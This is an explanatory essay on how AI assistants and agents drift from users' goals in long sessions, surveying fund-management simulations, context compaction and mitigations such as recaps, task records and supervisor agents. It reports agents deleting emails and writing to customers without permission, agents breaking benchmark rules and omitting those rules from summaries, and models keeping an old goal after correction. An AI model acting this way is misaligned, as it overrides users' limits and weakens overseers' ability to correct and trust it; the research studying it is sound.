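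The recordings also don't show mistakes that nobody noticed. Users who left almost all the code to the agent pushed back about as often as the others, and they kept more of what it wrote. Yet an automatic scanner found that their code introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, nearly four times the rate for code that people had written themselves. The users probably missed many of these, since such weaknesses rarely stop a program from working. When a user doesn't push back, she may be satisfied or may just not have looked.

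A recording also can't always show what a message meant. Anyone who later read the stationery maker's conversation would find "Forget the grip, look at the price", but not the phone call from the discount shops.

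## Drifting from a goal that has not changed

An assistant can also drift, meaning that it moves away from a goal the user still has.

Suppose the stationery maker gives an agent access to her mail. She asks it to read the complaints and work out why customers return the clips, and tells it not to write to any customer until she has approved the letter. It obeys for several hours. The next morning she finds that 40 customers have received a letter she never saw. At least four things could have gone wrong:

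- The order was no longer in the context. The complaints filled it up, and the software replaced the early messages with a summary that left the order out.
- The order was still there, but later text outweighed it, such as a run of emails from customers demanding an answer.
- A subgoal took over. The agent needed to know which batches were faulty, and it pursued that question at the expense of everything else she had said.
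- The agent copied a pattern. She had let it answer several suppliers directly, and it went on to answer customers in the same way.

The letters look the same in all four cases, but putting the order back into the context would fix the first case and might do little for the last. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes the first two cases and cites work by Gamage in which agents break prohibitions more often as a conversation gets longer. Gamage attributes this to the rule getting less of the model's attention in a long context, whereas *Governance Decay* is about rules that a summary has deleted.

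### A fund manager under pressure

To measure drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had a language model manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served only one of these goals. Every simulated quarter, the model read the latest prices and then bought and sold stocks.

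The model also receives messages that favour the other goal. Investors and employees complain about the fund's direction, and news articles praise its competitors, but nobody orders it to change its goal. The main drift score is the proportion of its available money that the model puts into the right stocks without these messages, minus the proportion with them. If the proportion is 80% without them and 60% with them, the score is 0.2.

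All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. They scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. A firmer prompt, which described the goal as the model's only goal and told it to ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in every case.

Some of the high scores may reflect judgement more than forgetfulness. A human manager told only to maximise profit might also listen to investors worried about emissions. The messages worked best when they appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, moved further from the profit goal than the two weaker ones, but improved more when the prompt ruled out the other goal.

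A harder version of the experiment tests whether a subgoal replaces the original goal. The model's real goal is low emissions, but it must first pursue profit until the fund reaches a certain size, then notice for itself that it's time to switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, some of which included 64 quarters of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. For all the models, drift increased with the time spent on the subgoal.

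The models were worse at undoing old decisions than at making new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, nearly stopped buying the wrong stocks but kept many of those it already held. The stationery maker's agent might stop placing new orders for cheap wire but leave last month's standing order in place.

Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction can't explain much of it. They then kept the user's messages from that phase but replaced the model's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, as it would if models copy whatever they seem to have been doing. The models that had drifted most in the original experiment also tended to be the most affected, but most of these correlations weren't statistically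 significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

A subgoal can also take over when nobody has given the agent a competing goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that has to find an actress and then use her name to answer a question. Its first search finds her, but it makes three more searches about the same film. In another example, the agent that checks answers for a team of agents keeps rejecting good ones. Each rejection looks like careful work, so this kind of drift is hard to notice from any single step. The examples don't show how common this drift is.

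### A history written by a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund experiment with newer models. Their score measures where the money is in each quarter, so a model that returns to the goal can get back to zero:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total money

A fund with 70% of its money in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. Uninvested money counts as half wrong.

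The models' goal was profit, but for 30 quarters they received messages urging them to care about the environment. GPT-4o mini drifted again. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not drift, apart from small fluctuations.

The researchers then took one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let each newer model continue it for ten quarters. The system prompt still gave profit as the goal, but the context contained 30 quarters of decisions that went against it. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini drifted further from the goal. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before they answer usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently pursued it.

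All of these continuations start from the same history, and a different history might have misled different models. But a test with a subgoal gave similar results. GPT-4o mini pursued low emissions for 32 quarters and then had ten more in which it should have returned to pursuing profit. When newer models continued from that history, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten quarters. Like Haiku, the others put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the stocks they already held.

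Unclear wording causes some of the drift. GPT-5-mini strayed from its goal when the prompt didn't specify that its budget included the stocks it already held, but not when the prompt did.

Arike and colleagues suggest that copying past decisions partly explains why a model can ignore 30 quarters of complaints but adopt a predecessor's bad habits. Under pressure alone, a model that begins well can stay on its goal by repeating its own first decisions. When it takes over a bad history, the same tendency works against the goal. Menon and colleagues also used an even firmer prompt than the one that had reduced drift in the first experiment, and their results don't show how much the prompt and the copying each contribute.

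Newer models might also resist pressure because they are better at ranking instructions. A model that always put the system prompt above the user would not give in to angry investors. To test this, Menon and colleagues set profit as the goal in the system prompt and immediately added a user message with the instruction to minimise emissions instead.

| Model | Takes over a drifted history | Follows the system prompt over the user | Adopts a new goal when the system prompt changes |
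| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Keeps to the goal | In every run | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifts further | More often than any model but these two | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard version | Drifts further | Rarely | Yes |

Obedience to the system prompt does not seem to be what protects a model from drift. Qwen3 resisted the bad history less well than its obedience would predict, and Gemini did not give in to the investors despite its tendency to obey users. Differences between the tests could explain this. The ranking test sets one direct order against another. The investors never give an order, so a model that obeys users can still ignore them, and a bad history contains only examples.

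The researchers also built a simulated emergency room, where the model has to decide the order of patients in a queue. Nearly all the models recovered from a bad history, and only Qwen3 stayed noticeably off task after taking over from an agent that had been under pressure. Earlier mistakes may be easier to correct here because ordering a queue involves fewer choices than running a fund, and the model can reorder the whole queue at once.

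### Orders that the summary leaves out

The system prompt stayed in the context throughout these simulations, but an instruction in an ordinary message may be lost during a long session. When the context is nearly full, an agent's software usually replaces the session with a summary written by a model, a process called compaction.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and not to act until she told it to. It deleted or archived hundreds of them. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her explanation that the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the size of her real inbox triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* gives the same account.

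Yue's explanation, that the agent lost her first message, is plausible but unproven. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says she had tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, but may have missed one. The loss of her first message also can't explain why the agent kept deleting after she had told it several times to stop. When she later asked whether it remembered her rule, it said yes, but her question repeated the rule, so the answer doesn't show that the agent had remembered it.

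Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent had to suggest deletions and wait for permission. After compaction, it received a scripted message to go on, such as "continue", that gave no permission to delete. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it made deletions afterwards in 30 of them.

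The summary lost the constraint in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). In the 25 sessions where the constraint survived, the agent deleted emails in two (8%). The 100 sessions aren't independent trials, because they come from 20 starting points, each continued with five different messages. Losing the constraint clearly matters, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the researchers restated the constraint after compaction.

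In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different constraints into long records of chats, tool use and web research, then had several programs compress the records. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. Constraints survived more often when they came late in the record or when the user called them important, but even with the most effective wording for stressing importance, fewer than 40% survived in the tool-use records.

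The average probably exaggerates the loss in ordinary use, partly because each chat record joined about 128 separate conversations on loosely similar topics. A constraint from the first conversation might reasonably seem irrelevant by the end. But no program kept more than 28.6% of the constraints that had been part of a real programming task from the start.

The problem seems milder in real users' sessions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026) took 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of programmers' conversations with coding agents, and used a language model to find 269 requests users had made before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone.

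So the stationery maker's summary would probably mention the 20 sheets and might well omit "don't write to my customers". Salle and colleagues think this happens because a summariser keeps what the agent needs to continue, and the agent can continue without knowing what it mustn't do. The agent can also recover a lost product description from its files, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

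They also ran agents on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild a program it can run but not read. The instructions forbid the agent to copy the original, go online or base its program on the original. On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of these three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, although the models had been explicitly asked to include constraints. More frequent compaction made little difference to how many tests the finished programs passed, so a developer who looked only at the scores wouldn't notice that the summaries had omitted rules.

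In these runs, the agents began cheating before the first compaction, so they did not start because compaction had dropped the rule against it. The researchers suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to include that rule in a summary.

### Does drift keep growing?

People often assume that small departures from the aim add up, so that a long enough conversation always goes wrong. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that the departure usually settles at some level instead. They measure it by comparing the model with a reference, GPT-4.1, which has the original goal and reads the same conversation. At turn t, the tested model gives each possible next word y a probability q(y), and the reference gives it p(y). The divergence is

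D_t = Σ q(y) × log( q(y) / p(y) )

which is zero when the two agree completely and grows as they differ. They describe how it changes from one turn to the next as

D_(t+1) = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

Here g(D_t) is the systematic change, which may depend on how far the model has already moved. The term η_t is random variation, which the researchers assume stays within fixed limits. The term δ_t is the effect of any correction, such as a reminder of the goal.

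How the drift develops depends on g. If we leave out the noise and the corrections and suppose that g(D) = 4 + b × D, a perfectly aligned model moves 4 units away in its first turn, and b determines what happens as the gap widens.

| | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b = −0.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |
| b = 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| b = 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 8.8 | 14.6 | 21.5 |

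In the first row, each turn still adds 4 to the divergence, but it also removes half of what had built up. At 8 the two effects cancel, and the divergence stops growing. In the second row, errors add up, and in the third, each error makes the next one larger.

Dongre and colleagues estimated both numbers from their own conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the constant was 29.2 instead of 4, and b was −1.43. Starting from zero, the divergence would go to 29.2, 16.6, 22.0 and then 19.7, alternating above and below 20.4 as it got closer to that value. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, b was −1.05, and the divergence would settle at about 14.8 almost at once.

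These figures are good evidence that divergence didn't grow in the conversations they studied, but weaker evidence that anything pulls it back. If each turn's divergence were an independent draw around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and the estimate of b would be near −1, which is about what they found for the 70B model. The estimates are also rough because the conversations in the main test had only eight turns. For the 8B model with reminders, b was −2.44, which, taken literally, would make the swings grow without end.

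A stable level of divergence isn't necessarily a good one. In simulated conversations with a shop or an airline, the tested models played customers with a fixed goal. Their divergence stayed within a narrow band, but another model gave them average scores of only 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5 for keeping to their role and goal. Some of the divergence may be a harmless difference in style from GPT-4.1. In the main test, the model had to write three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational tone and a personal anecdote. Those requests look much like a user changing her mind, though the system prompt called the original rules mandatory.

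The loss of rules through compaction fits the accumulating view better. In the runs by Salle and colleagues, the first summary had lost 0.92 of the three ProgramBench rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary is based on the one before, so a rule that drops out rarely has a way back. (Only runs with many compactions contribute to the later figures. If those came mostly from models that drop more rules anyway, some of the rise is due to the mix of models.)

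In the fund simulations, GPT-5.1 returned to its goal after taking over the bad history, as a model with a strong pull back would, while Qwen3 moved further away. Both still had the goal in their system prompt. Keeping an instruction in the context therefore lets a model return to it at any turn, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Once the instruction is gone, the model can return to it only if the user repeats it or the model finds it written down elsewhere.

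### The trouble with an agent that never moves

Reducing drift can make an agent more dangerous. Bostrom's paper-clip machine is a threat partly because it never drifts from its goal. Menon and colleagues point out that an agent that holds firmly to its goal may also be harder to correct, and that a deceptive agent could do only limited harm while current agents cannot pursue a goal steadily over long periods.

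One of their tests shows a mild form of the problem. A model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers didn't announce the change, so the models may have missed it rather than refused to follow it, but either way they put money into the wrong companies for the new goal.

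A model can hold to its goal and still accept correction, at least in these simulations. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini resisted the investors' pressure, kept to their goal after a bad history, and switched at once when the system prompt changed. But in every run they also ignored the user's direct order to minimise emissions, because it conflicted with the system prompt. If the stationery maker were using an assistant on a wire supplier's website, this steadiness would serve the supplier.

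A low drift score also doesn't show whether the goal was worth following. In the simulated emergency room, the system prompt instructs the model to put insured patients first. The messages that count as pressure are requests to treat the sickest first. At every step, each critical patient still in the queue has a 20% chance of dying, yet a model that leaves them waiting to treat insured patients first gets a perfect score.

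## Methods that keep the work tied to the task

An assistant that stays on task helps the stationery maker only if it started with the right goal. She has more control over that goal than a developer does, because she can put more into her first message.

### What the user can write

She might have typed: "Customers return our paper clips because they slip off stacks of 20 sheets, and I want that to stop. Help me find the cheapest clip that holds 20 sheets without tearing the paper. My budget is fixed, and nobody should write to customers before I've seen the letter." This message includes her purpose, standard and limits, and would take her about a minute to type.

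There is good evidence that giving the details at the start helps. In the experiments on piecemeal requests, models usually did best with complete instructions, and the two strongest coding agents in SWE-INTERACT solved about twice as many tasks that way. Background knowledge may help too. Some of the database questions that Tack and colleagues used require specialist knowledge, which the test set supplies as a hint. Without the hint, GPT-5.5's score fell by 3.6% when the question came in a single message and by 9.0% when the request changed during the conversation. The test used only 100 questions, so a handful of answers account for the difference.

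There is less evidence for stating the purpose of a request, because these experiments didn't compare the same request with and without its purpose. Armies have long included the commander's intent in orders so that officers can still act sensibly when the plan no longer fits the situation. In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Shattuck (2000) had battalion commanders write orders, then presented the company commanders under them with unexpected events. The company commanders' decisions matched what their battalion commander wanted in only 34% of cases. This shows that written intent can be poorly understood even between professionals who train for it, but not how the officers would have done without it.

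Stating the purpose is sensible advice, though no direct test supports it. If the supplier runs out of ridged wire, an assistant that knows about the returns can look for another way to stop the slipping, which it couldn't do if it knew only "use ridged wire."

The user can also check whether the assistant understood her intent by asking it to describe the task before it starts work. The stationery maker could write, "First tell me what you think I want, how we'll know it worked, and what you'll leave alone." If the answer mentions higher output, she can correct the misunderstanding before the assistant writes a plan.

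Having the assistant say what it thinks the user wants is probably most useful when the user moves to a new task. In the test by Tack and colleagues, GPT-5.1 was worse at saying what the user wanted after a change of task than after new details or revisions. Nobody corrected its wrong answers, so the test doesn't show how much a user would gain by correcting them. An assistant that understands the request can also still do the work incorrectly.

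### Starting again

If a conversation has gone wrong, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* recommends gathering the requirements into one message and starting a new conversation with it. The user can ask the assistant to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and paste the result into the new conversation. In the paper's tests, models kept 95.1% of their original score when they received all the pieces of an instruction together.

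However, the researchers had prepared those pieces themselves and checked that nothing was missing. An assistant that has lost track of the task might leave out a requirement or add one of its own guesses, such as the cheaper wire. The stationery maker should read the consolidated message before using it, starting with the limits, since summaries tend to omit them.

The same researchers also suggest trying again, because the quality of a model's answers varies so much. If each attempt at a customer letter has a 60% chance of being good, as with the second assistant in the earlier example, and two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is good is 84%. The second attempt helps only if the user can tell which letter is better, and letters are easier to judge than the design of a clip.

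### Repeating the requirements

Software can repeat the requirements so that the user doesn't have to. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tested two ways of doing this with older OpenAI models on programming, database, mathematics and software-command tasks. The first repeated everything the user had said before in each new message. The second added a single recap at the end of the conversation.

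| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with a recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final recap recovered about half of GPT-4o's lost performance, while constant repetition recovered less than a fifth. For GPT-4o-mini, the recap recovered 44% and repetition 31%. Repetition may help less because the model still writes early answers from an incomplete list, and those answers stay in the context.

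The recap had an advantage in this test because it also told the assistant that its previous answers were wrong and gave it another attempt, and only the best attempt counted. The researchers call the method unrealistic because software can't know which message will be the last. But a user often knows when she has listed everything, so she can send a recap herself.

A closing restatement also helped agents in the simulated delivery and travel services that Zhang and colleagues used. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.594 when the user changed her mind and didn't restate her final request at the end. When she restated it in the closing messages, the average was 0.720, about the same as the 0.697 it scored when she gave the final request at the start. The share of tasks it completed perfectly didn't change, so the restatement only improved partly finished work.

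A general warning to the model helped much less. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tested adding a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might not give all the information at once and that the model could ask for clarification. The model's average score rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. Its score for programming rose by almost seven points, but its score for writing commands for other software fell by six. The test may understate the value of asking questions, because the simulated user never revealed more than one piece of information per turn, however good the question was.

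Tack and colleagues tried a similar general reminder with GPT-5.5 on database queries, telling it at every turn to review the conversation before answering. This helped, but less than restating the current request, which gained ten points after two changes of task. The test had only 100 questions, so the exact size of that gain is uncertain.

### Reminders of a goal that hasn't changed

Reminders can also help when the user hasn't added or changed anything. Dongre and colleagues had models play customers in simulated conversations with a shop or an airline, and reminded the models of their goal at the fourth and seventh turns.

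| Model | Change in divergence from GPT-4.1 | Judge's score out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5% | 2.84 → 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | −6.5% | 2.86 → 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −11.8% | 2.69 → 3.42 |

The improvement was clearer in the assessments of the judge, another AI model, than in the measure of divergence. In some conversations, the divergence started to grow again after a reminder.

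Their model of drift explains why this can happen. In the earlier example, each turn removes half of the existing divergence and adds 4, so the divergence settles at 8. If a single reminder reduces it by 3, it falls to 5, then rises to 6.5 and 7.25 over the next two turns. A reminder that reduced it by 3 at every turn would make it settle at 2. If real conversations work like this, a single reminder has only a temporary effect.

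The measurements support this only loosely. In a separate writing task, Dongre and colleagues estimated that reminders lowered the resting level for the smaller Llama model from 20.4 to 17.6, but raised it for the larger one from 14.8 to 15.7. They also report two incompatible sets of judge's scores. In the second table, models score above 4 even without reminders. Scores rise with reminders in both sets, so reminders probably help, but the size of the effect is unclear.

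Repeating a limit can matter more than repeating a goal. After compaction, Wang and colleagues restated the rule against deleting emails, and the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. This is a large reduction, but it still leaves too many deletions.

### Rewriting the conversation as one request

Liu and colleagues put a second model, which they call a mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice. The assistant then answers that request without seeing the earlier exchange, which a reminder would leave in the context.

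To teach the mediator to do this, another model compares failed conversations with complete instructions for the same tasks and writes a short list of rules. Under one rule, the mediator collects facts only from the user's messages and ignores the assistant's guesses. Under another, it puts the facts in a sensible order, with the main question at the end.

| Model | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
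| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered between 55% and 62% of the loss. All three models gained 40 points or more when writing commands for other software, but only 7.5 to 13 points in mathematics. The results also varied less between attempts.

An ordinary summary helped GPT-4o-mini far less. It raised the model's average score by about one point but lowered its score on database queries from 52.5 to 44.9. A summary describes what happened in the conversation, so the assistant still has to work out what the user wants now.

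The mediator also did better than the final recap in the earlier experiment, with which GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5 on the same four kinds of task, even though the recap listed every requirement exactly and the mediator had to find them in the conversation. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from removing the old exchange. But Li and colleagues recovered only about a seventh of the loss when they replaced the assistant's replies and left the user's messages scattered. Gathering the requirements and removing the old answers seem to work best together. The comparison between the mediator and the recap is indirect, since Liu and colleagues also put the pieces in a more natural order.

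This is the closest test of the advice to consolidate and start again, and the results support that advice fairly well. The test's main weakness is that the researchers took the examples for the rules from the same collection as the test problems, five from each task, so the mediator may have learned how these particular simulated users write.

Ignoring the assistant's replies could also cause trouble in ordinary conversations. If the assistant shows the stationery maker three clips and she answers "the second one, but cheaper", a mediator that uses only her words can't identify the clip.

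### Recording what still applies

When a user changes her mind, a list of everything she has said may contain both the old requirement and the new one. Zhang and colleagues built StateForge, which records the requirements still in force. After each message, a model called the tracker adds, replaces or deletes entries. It records requirements separately from the conclusions that depend on them, so that deleting a requirement also deletes its conclusions, such as the slow bending speed in the earlier example.

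The system places the record just before the user's latest message, where the assistant reads it after the older conversation. Another component checks that the answer has the right format and can order a new one. These are the results for Qwen3.5-122B on 125 tasks:

| What the model received | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation alone | 0.367 |
| A running summary | 0.354 |
| A compacted history | 0.392 |
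| The conversation and StateForge's record | 0.467 |
| The conversation and the exact final requirements | 0.549 |
| The final request alone | 0.778 |

StateForge raised the share of tasks with full marks from 26% to 37%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in average score runs from 0.030 to 0.171, so some improvement is likely, but it could be small.

Even a perfect record would have closed less than half of the gap. This gives a user who has changed her mind several times another reason to start a new conversation.

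It is also unclear whether the careful structure of the record matters. In a second set of runs, Zhang and colleagues compared StateForge with two plain recaps that used about as many model calls and as much text. StateForge scored 0.428, and the recaps scored 0.441 and 0.403. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The benefit may come mostly from the extra effort spent restating the current request just before the answer.

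### Agents that work unattended

A user can correct a chat reply before acting on it, but an agent may take dozens of steps before the user checks its work. Developers commonly have agents write a plan first. *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (Anthropic, 2025) advises keeping notes outside the context so that an agent can reread them after compaction. An instruction such as "don't write to customers" is worth keeping in a file, but the agent still has to read and follow it.

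Developers also have agents check their results before declaring a task finished. For the stationery maker, an acceptance test could be "nine out of ten sample clips hold 20 sheets of office paper for a day without tearing them". She should write it before the work starts, since the agent might otherwise choose a test that its design already passes. It also helps to hide a second test from the agent, as SpecBench does. Hers could use glossy paper.

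Shen and colleagues point out that an agent can depart from its plan, and that a final check may come after the agent has wasted much of its effort or done something it can't undo. So the agent should wait for approval before taking irreversible steps such as sending letters or deleting files.

Requiring approval works best if the software enforces it. In the email experiment, some agents deleted messages even with the rule restated in their context. If the mail program won't send anything until the stationery maker presses a button, an agent that forgets her rule can only leave a draft. She would still have to read what she approves. If she had to approve every trivial step, she would soon press the button without looking, so it makes sense to reserve approval for steps with lasting effects. None of the experiments described here measured how well approval buttons work.

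Shen and colleagues tested supervision of an agent while it works. They trained a second agent to read the goal and the record of the first agent's actions, then decide whether to step in. At each step, the second agent makes a yes-or-no judgement that takes little compute. If the answer is yes, it reasons at greater length and sends the first agent an instruction.

The supervisor learns from past runs. The researchers stop a run partway through, try several interventions, and continue the run several times after each one and without any. The value of intervening at that point is

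q = (1/G) × Σ |R_j − b|

where G is the number of interventions they tried, R_j is the average result after intervention j, and b is the average result without one. Suppose an agent would succeed in 40% of runs if left alone, and in 70%, 40% and 20% after three different instructions. Then q is (30 + 0 + 20) / 3, or about 17 percentage points.

This number counts harm as well as benefit, because it measures how much is at stake at that moment. A separate part of the training teaches the supervisor which instruction to give. It rewards an intervention only if the result is above the average of all the results, including the one without intervention. Here the average is 42.5%, so only the first instruction is rewarded.

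On seven sets of search questions, an untrained supervisor raised the agent's score by 1.84 points. The trained supervisor raised it by 6.66 points while stepping in less than once per task on average, and by 17.11 points when it stepped in as often as possible. In a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor made the results worse, while a trained one improved them by 5.34 points.

Supervision therefore needs skill, and simply adding another model can do harm. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from returning the agent to its goal and how much from helping it search. The search questions also had known answers. A supervisor that misread the stationery maker's goal as "more clips" would keep returning the agent to the wrong task.

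### Training on whole conversations

Training that rewards each reply separately does little to encourage a model to ask a question now that would lead to a better result three turns later. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates how the conversation might continue after a possible reply, then rewards that reply according to how well the whole conversation goes.

Replying to the stationery maker's first message with a question about the current clips would earn a higher reward than immediately planning a second shift. The question would lead to a shorter conversation and a better result. A judge who read only the first reply might be pleased with the plan, but the simulated conversation would go on to include her objection and a second plan.

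The trained models did 18.5% better than the baselines on average in tasks including writing, programming and mathematics. In a study with 201 people, users were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. The human study matters because the models were trained with simulated users and could have learned to please only them.

*Found in Conversation* reported 75–100% recovery, more than the mediator or the final recap achieved when instructions arrived in pieces, though the tests and models differ.

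Models can also learn to track changing requirements. Zhang and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on examples in which another model worked out the current requirements before answering. Its average score on conversations where users changed their minds rose from 0.296 to 0.461 without a separate tracker. Its score on requests that were complete from the start fell slightly, from 0.745 to 0.718. The model learned from examples, so the study doesn't test the effect of rewarding a whole conversation.

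Training for long conversations has the same weakness as any other training with a proxy. Simulated users often behave unlike real ones. Kim and colleagues found that simulators asked for work the original users had never wanted, and a model trained with such simulators may learn to offer extra work. The reward also depends on what the designer counts as a good conversation. If it strongly favors short conversations, the model may stop asking questions too soon.

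### A record for the paper clips

The stationery maker can't retrain her assistant, but she can ask it to keep a task record, a short written statement of the aim, the standard, the limits and any open questions. The version below also lists the assistant's own choices, following StateForge, which separates requirements from conclusions. Nobody has tested this exact format.

After the first exchange, the record lists the aim of ending the returns, the fixed budget, and the rule that no letter goes to customers without approval. The number of sheets is still an open question. Three later messages change the record.

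The first adds a requirement: "It has to hold 20 sheets, and I want the cheapest clip that does." The assistant fills in the standard and marks the question as settled. It then mistakenly proposes thicker wire, which holds 30 sheets and costs 55 cents a box, and a test plan that also requires 30 sheets.

In the second message, she corrects the assistant: "Forget the grip, look at the price. Twenty sheets is plenty." Her aim and standard haven't changed, so the assistant keeps those entries. It crosses out the thicker wire and the 30-sheet test and chooses the ridged wire, which holds 22 sheets for 46 cents. To avoid repeating the mistake, it also notes that grip beyond 20 sheets has no value to her.

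The third is a revision: "A chain of discount shops will buy everything we make if it's under 35 cents a box. Their customers clip five sheets at most. Let's do that instead." This changes both the aim and the standard. The ridged wire was right for the old standard but costs too much for the new one, so the assistant replaces it with the thinner wire, which holds 10 sheets and costs 32 cents.

| | After the new requirement | After the correction | After the revision |
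| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | End the returns | End the returns | Supply the discount shops |
| Standard | Cheapest clip that holds 20 sheets | The same; more grip adds nothing | Holds 5 sheets, under 35 cents a box |
| Limits | Fixed budget; no torn paper; no letters without approval | The same | The same |
| Assistant's choices | Thicker wire; test with 30 sheets | Ridged wire; test with 20 sheets | Thinner wire; test with 5 sheets |
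| Open questions | None | None | Will existing customers get this clip too? |

The last open question matters because her existing customers are already returning a clip that holds 15 sheets. If the firm sends them the thinner one, they will return even more boxes. She doesn't say in the new message whether she still wants to supply them, so the assistant should ask before it changes the production plan.

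The limits still apply because the revision doesn't remove them. An assistant that rewrote the whole record from her latest message could easily lose the rule about letters. It is safer to change only the entries her message affects and keep each limit in her own words until she removes it.

A mistake in the record can persist through the rest of the conversation. Suppose her second message had been only "Forget the grip, look at the price", and the assistant had written "grip no longer matters". At every later turn, it would read that entry as her current wish and choose the thinner wire for customers who need 20 sheets. After compaction, the entry might be all that remained of the exchange, and an agent that checked its work against the record would find nothing wrong.

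A bad record can be worse than none. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-122B averaged only 0.156 when a very small model, with 2 billion parameters, kept the record for it, compared with 0.367 in an earlier run with no record. But a fairly small model can keep a good record. One with 9 billion parameters kept it about as well as Qwen itself, and further training considerably improved the smaller model's results.

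The stationery maker can catch many such errors if the assistant shows her the changed entries next to the words that prompted them. She would see "grip no longer matters" beside her remark about the price and could answer, "No, it still has to hold 20." She is also more likely to keep checking, because one changed line is quicker to read than the whole record.
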